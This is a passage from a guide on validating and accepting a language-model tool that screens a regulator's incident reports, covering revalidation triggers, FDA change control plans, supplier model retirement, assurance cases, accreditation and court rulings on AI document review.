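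The choice of known cases can also make the comparison unfair. Assessors confirm about 1,800 serious reports a year, but the old version flagged every one of them, so on these reports the new version could only match it or do worse. The serious cases should come from random samples and from incidents that the regulator learned of in other ways. The team should also rerun the old version on the day of the test instead of using its stored answers, and check how many of its answers change between two runs.

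The team can learn more from a silent trial on live reports, and it needs few labels. If both versions process 20,000 new reports and disagree on 250, assessors need to read only those 250, which takes about 25 hours. Suppose they find 14 serious reports that only the new version flagged and 6 that only the old one did. The new version found 8 more of the roughly 400 serious reports, so its recall is about 2 percentage points higher. The trial can't show how many serious reports both versions missed, so it measures only the difference in recall.

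### When to validate again

Full revalidation means testing the tool against its pass criteria on a new random sample. Doing that after every small edit would be wasteful. Partial revalidation covers only the parts that a change could affect, and is reasonable when comparing the old and new versions can reveal any harm.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New scanner or intake software | Partial: repeat the intake checks and run the known cases |
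| Reworded prompt | Partial: repeat the behavioural tests and compare versions on the known cases |
| A new industry or report form | Partial: label a random sample of the new reports, and send them all to assessors until the tool passes |
| A model update that loses more recall than the agreed limit | Reject the update, or investigate and then fully revalidate |
| A different model | Full |
| A new definition of "serious" | Full, after relabelling the affected reference answers |
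| A new use for the output | Full, with new pass criteria |
| Four or more serious reports in the monthly sample | Investigate, and fully revalidate if a second sample confirms the fall |

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for stopping. Crossing either should lead to an investigation, and the tool should be suspended if safety is at risk. The paper also recommends a rollback plan and finding the cause before retraining. Restoring an older version helps if the tool has changed, but not if the reports have. If the regulator has to stop screening and can't roll back, assessors can still read only 3,000 of every 100,000 reports, so the regulator needs to decide beforehand which ones.

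### Change control plans

Medical device makers have a formal way to agree on such rules in advance. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally requires a new application to the FDA. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can use its first application to request approval for specific future changes to an AI device. Such a plan has three parts, which the regulator could copy even though its tool isn't a medical device.

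| Part of the plan | Contents | Example for the incident-report tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Adding new industry terms to the prompt, with the definition of "serious" unchanged |
| Modification protocol | How to develop, test and introduce each change, with acceptance criteria | Compare versions on the known cases, allow a loss of at most 2 points of recall, and stay within 3,000 flagged or declined reports |
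| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how to reduce the risks | New terms might improve recall for companies but not for the public, so test the public's reports separately |

A manufacturer doesn't need to apply again for a planned change if it follows the protocol, but it has to follow the plan exactly, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Under the 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, failing to meet an acceptance criterion is a deviation, and a manufacturer that introduces a significant change anyway will probably need a new application. Selling a device that deviates from its plan can also be illegal. These rules make it harder to lower a threshold after a disappointing result.

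The FDA recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to verify and validate. This suits a manufacturer that controls its own model better than one that builds on another company's language model, because switching to whatever model the supplier offers next is hardly a specific change. The agency hasn't settled how to treat such devices. In August 2026 it asked for views on regulating generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026), and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* reports that it received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026).

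### When the supplier retires the model

Pinning a version works only while the supplier keeps running it. The tool that Gallifant and colleagues tested uses GPT-4.1 mini. Their study appeared on 29 October 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 mini. Its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires less.

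Validation evidence for the old model doesn't transfer to its replacement, even if the supplier recommends the replacement and it scores higher on benchmarks. The regulator has to treat the replacement as a different model and validate the tool in full. Three months is a short time for that. Having two people label each of 15,000 random reports to find about 300 serious ones would take 3,000 hours, so the regulator would need about seven full-time readers to finish in time.

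The regulator can save most of that work if it has kept an earlier test set, because the reference answers remain usable after the old model is shut down. This only works if nobody has used the reports in that set to tune the new prompt, and the regulator should add a sample of recent reports in case the reports have changed. It should run the old and new models side by side before the shutdown, as OpenAI advises, because it can't rerun the old one afterwards. It should keep the test cases and scoring software on its own computers. OpenAI is also closing its evaluation service, which is already read-only and is due to shut down on 30 November 2026.

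If no replacement passes in time, the regulator can use the new model only to order the queue, provided it meets the criterion for that use and assessors can read every report. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay to keep using a retired model. A regulator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids forced retirement, but the open models that Gallifant and colleagues tried were less accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. Newer ones may do better. Even if the model never changes, the regulator still needs the monthly sample, because the reports and the definition of "serious" can change.

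## Deciding whether to accept the tool

Suppose the regulator has run only the small elusion test, on 1,500 unflagged reports. Estimated recall is 90% but could be as low as 76%, so the tool has not met the 85% criterion, although it may well be good enough.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is good enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, the reasoning for it, the evidence and the known doubts. Engineers have long written such cases for oil platforms, railways and aircraft. An assurance case may contain the same evidence as a folder of test reports, but it also makes untested claims obvious.

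The regulator's main claim is that the tool can safely select which reports assessors read. The argument is that this claim is true if all of the following smaller claims are true.

| Claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives the whole report | Nonsense words added to every page reached the model | The team tested only the current scanners |
| The tool finds at least 85% of serious reports | The elusion test | Recall could be as low as 76% |
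| It works for reports from the public | A handful of test reports | Recall for this group may be only 20% |
| Assessors recognise the serious reports it flags | None yet | Nobody has reread the 800 reports they dismissed |
| The regulator will notice if the tool gets worse | A monthly sample of 500 unflagged reports | A fall to 80% recall could go unnoticed for months |

Strong evidence for one claim can't make up for weak evidence for another. For example, perfect scanning doesn't prevent the model from misjudging a report that it reads in full.

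The people who write an assurance case usually want the tool to be accepted, so the case needs a reader who is looking for reasons to reject it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

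### Independence and accreditation

In independent verification and validation, people outside the development team do the checking. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Testers should choose their own methods, answer to a different manager and have a budget that the developers don't control. A consultant the supplier hires to test its product may be highly skilled but isn't financially independent. The regulator could have assessors from another office label the sample, and someone whose career doesn't depend on the project could make the final decision.

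In the US military, deciding whether to accept a model or simulation is a formal step called accreditation. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines accreditation as the official certification that a model or simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. An accreditation authority makes the decision using evidence from verification and validation. Approval covers only the specified purpose.

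The instruction also gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on whether simulated foreign forces are realistic, so a team developing a weapon can't approve its own simulation of the enemy. For operational tests, guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, requires the test agency to set the acceptability criteria and make its own assessment. DOT&E must agree to the plan before the test agency carries it out.

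### Four responses to the failed test

The regulator could label a larger sample, lower the flagging threshold, use the tool only to order the queue, or reject the tool. The table is based on an assumed true recall of 90% and reading time of six minutes.

| Choice | Extra reading | Serious reports found, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sample to 10,000 unflagged reports | 850 hours, once | About 1,820 |
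| Also flag the 7,400 reports that the tool almost flagged | 740 hours per 100,000 reports, plus 150 hours for a new test | 1,950 |
| Use the tool only to order the queue | 9,740 hours per 100,000 reports | Up to 2,000, if assessors overlook none |
| Reject the tool and read 3,000 random reports | 40 hours per 100,000 reports | About 60 |

The tool passes if assessors find no more than 21 serious reports in the extended sample of 10,000. They would find between 20 and 21 on average, so the tool has about a 60% chance of passing. Extending the sample to 15,000 raises that to about 80% but takes 1,350 extra hours. Sampling more heavily from the reports that the tool almost flagged could roughly halve the reading.

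Extending a failed test gives the tool another chance to pass by luck, but the added risk is small here because the first 1,500 reports could have produced a pass only if none of them were serious. For a tool with 85% recall, the probability of that was less than 1%. The regulator should still fix the new sample size in advance and not extend it a second time.

Lowering the threshold costs about the same in the first year, assuming 100,000 reports a year, but finds 150 more serious reports instead of about 20. It also makes the tool easier to validate. If only 50 serious reports remain among the other 90,000, the tool has about an 80% chance of passing on a new sample of 1,500.

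The obstacle is the limit of 3,000 readings. That limit was based on staffing, not safety, so the regulator's leadership can raise it after the test without letting a worse tool through. Lowering the 85% requirement instead would let a worse tool through. The extra 740 hours are less than half of one assessor's working year, and raising the limit is probably the best choice if the money is available. However, assessors may start to skim, because four out of five flagged reports will be harmless.

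Using the tool to order the queue is safest for the public, but it is practical only if the regulator can read every report. In that case, rejecting the tool does little harm. If assessors would otherwise read 3,000 randomly chosen reports, rejecting the tool would mean missing more than 1,700 serious reports because of doubt about a few hundred.

### What a conditional acceptance should record

Conditional acceptance allows limited use of the tool while the regulator resolves a doubt. The Department of Defense's instruction lists the minimum contents of an accreditation record, including the version, the intended use, the criteria, the results, the limitations and who made the decision. The regulator should add conditions and an end date to the record.

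| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Screening typed reports in English, at the lower threshold |
| Version | The exact model, prompt, retrieval index and intake software |
| Evidence | Both elusion tests, including the one the tool failed |
| Conditions | Assessors read every report from the public, and nobody treats an unflagged report as cleared |
| Monitoring | 500 unflagged reports a month, with an investigation if four or more are serious |
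| End date | Screening stops after six months unless the tool has passed a full test |
| Decision | The name of the official who accepted the remaining risk, and the reasons |

Without an end date, a temporary exception can easily become permanent.

Lawyers have more freedom to compromise. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that parties to a lawsuit avoid committing to specific figures before a review, and say that the parties may accept a lower result if improving it would cost too much. In one of their examples, recall is 67% with an interval of 41% to 83%, a width they attribute to the rarity of relevant documents rather than to a fault in the method. That rarity explains the uncertainty but doesn't reduce the number of missed documents. Both sides of a lawsuit can negotiate over that risk, whereas people who live near a dangerous site have no such say in the regulator's decision.

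### What a buyer of a closed model can't inspect

Chandrasekaran and colleagues divide buyers by how much of the system they can see. A white-box buyer has the training data, code and weights (the model's parameters). A grey-box buyer has only the material used to adapt an existing model. A black-box buyer has none of these. Most buyers of commercial language models are black-box buyers, so they have to rely on outside tests and the contract.

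| Hidden from the buyer | What outside tests can show | What to demand by contract |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How well the model does on unpublished reports | The date when training data ended |
| Weights and internal workings | How often it errs, but rarely why | Raw outputs, and help with investigating failures |
| Changes to the model | Many changes, but only after they happen | A fixed version, and enough notice of retirement to validate a replacement |
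| What the supplier does with the reports | Almost nothing | A ban on training with them, a right to deletion, and a right to audit |

In validation, a random sample measures recall equally well whether or not the regulator can see the model's weights. Access to the weights matters more when something goes wrong. If the supplier has added a filter that occasionally blocks graphic reports, the regulator may see only that some answers are missing.

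Testing a tool's output can't show how the supplier handles data, including whether it has kept a copy of a report. US courts have begun to require written protections. *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point* (Smith, 2026) describes a ruling that parties can't upload confidential data to an AI tool unless a contract bars the provider from training on it. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports a decision of 2 December against a defendant who had given an AI agent access to confidential files. The defendant argued that the files never left a local drive, but the judge found a violation because the defendant had not first certified the required deletion, access and security safeguards in writing.

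Deleting data can conflict with the need to keep records. Under "zero data retention", a supplier doesn't store prompts or outputs. Robinson's *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (2026) describes a US Justice Department memorandum of 3 December that names this arrangement and tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records give a reliable account of what its staff and its AI did. The memorandum creates no new legal duties. The regulator can resolve the conflict by keeping complete logs itself and having the supplier delete everything. The regulator's logs should include prompts. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a ruling that the prompts used to choose an expert witness's documents were part of the basis for the expert's opinions. Nobody in that case had kept a complete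 record of the prompts.

### Courts and AI document review

US courts don't accredit review tools. The federal rules require a reasonable search, proportional to the needs of the case. Ahmadia and colleagues call it a misconception that a review is complete once it reaches a fixed recall, such as 75% or 80%.

In March 2026 the Legalweek conference staged a mock hearing on whether a language model could decide which documents a party must hand over. Andrew Peck, the retired judge who in 2012 wrote the first opinion approving technology-assisted review, played the judge and found the method defensible because of its recall and precision. Cameron, in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, objected that recall and precision measure retrieval, not interpretation. They don't show whether the model produced faithful summaries or had good reasons for calling a document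 privileged.

Cameron is right about summaries and reasons, which need their own tests, but the objection is weaker for a yes-or-no decision. If a model mistakes an email about destroying evidence for office housekeeping and leaves it out, an expert who labels a random sample containing that email will count it as a miss. Any misinterpretation that excludes a relevant document therefore lowers recall. Cameron would also accept generative AI if it proved at least as accurate and reliable as the older tools, and proving that would require much the same figures.

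In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn planned to have Relativity's aiR make the final decisions on 204,444 documents, with people checking samples. The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human reviewers, but the judge refused their request on 30 June. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) explain in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that the judge refused because LinkedIn had already disclosed what the parties' existing protocol required, and because the plaintiffs had pointed to no specific deficiency, only to the number of documents.

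The decision doesn't settle the issue Cameron raised. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the plaintiffs never challenged the plan to let the tool make final decisions, and the order doesn't bind other courts. Only the party with the documents can measure elusion, yet the order requires its opponent to show a gap before seeing the result. A DLA Piper commentary (2026) that Peck co-wrote still treats elusion, precision and recall as important parts of a defensible review.

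Parties to a lawsuit can agree on what to disclose about a tool and how to test its results. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that a court order of 7 July in *James v. Cerebras* adopted terms both sides had negotiated. The parties must disclose the model version and all prompts, and sample the excluded documents at 95% confidence with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. They expect no more than 3% of the excluded documents to be relevant.

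That figure may be reasonable in a lawsuit where many documents are relevant. If 30,000 of 100,000 documents are relevant and the tool excludes 70,000, an elusion of 3% means that it misses 2,100 relevant documents and has a recall of 93%. The figure would be useless for the regulator, because 3% of the 97,400 unflagged reports is 2,922, which is more than the total number of serious reports, so a tool that flagged nothing would pass.

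Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes from the two cases that lawyers who want such figures must ask for them at the start. The same applies when a regulator buys a tool, because the regulator has far more influence over the supplier before signing the contract than after.

### Where the rules set a threshold

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. Their instructions for use must state the accuracy level and how the provider measured it. High-risk uses include helping authorities to examine asylum claims, though the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the version passed in 2024, these duties apply to most listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission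 proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a buyer should check the current text for the date that applies.

US defence and intelligence rules also leave users to set the acceptable error rate. The Department of Defense's instruction on models and simulations, in effect since September 2024, bases the amount of checking on the importance and risk of the decision. It does not specifically cover document-screening tools, but its procedure would suit them. The White House's 2025 memorandum on AI in federal agencies, M-25-21, exempts national security systems. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets no maximum error rate for the software that analysts use.

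| Rule or order | Numerical threshold | Who judges whether the tool is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| US federal discovery rules | None | The party producing the documents, then a judge if someone shows a specific deficiency |
| *James v. Cerebras* order | Elusion of no more than 3% | The parties, by agreement |
| EU AI Act | None | The provider, subject to checks by the authorities |
| US defence simulation rules | None | The accreditation authority |
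| Intelligence Community Directive 203 | None | Analysts and their managers |
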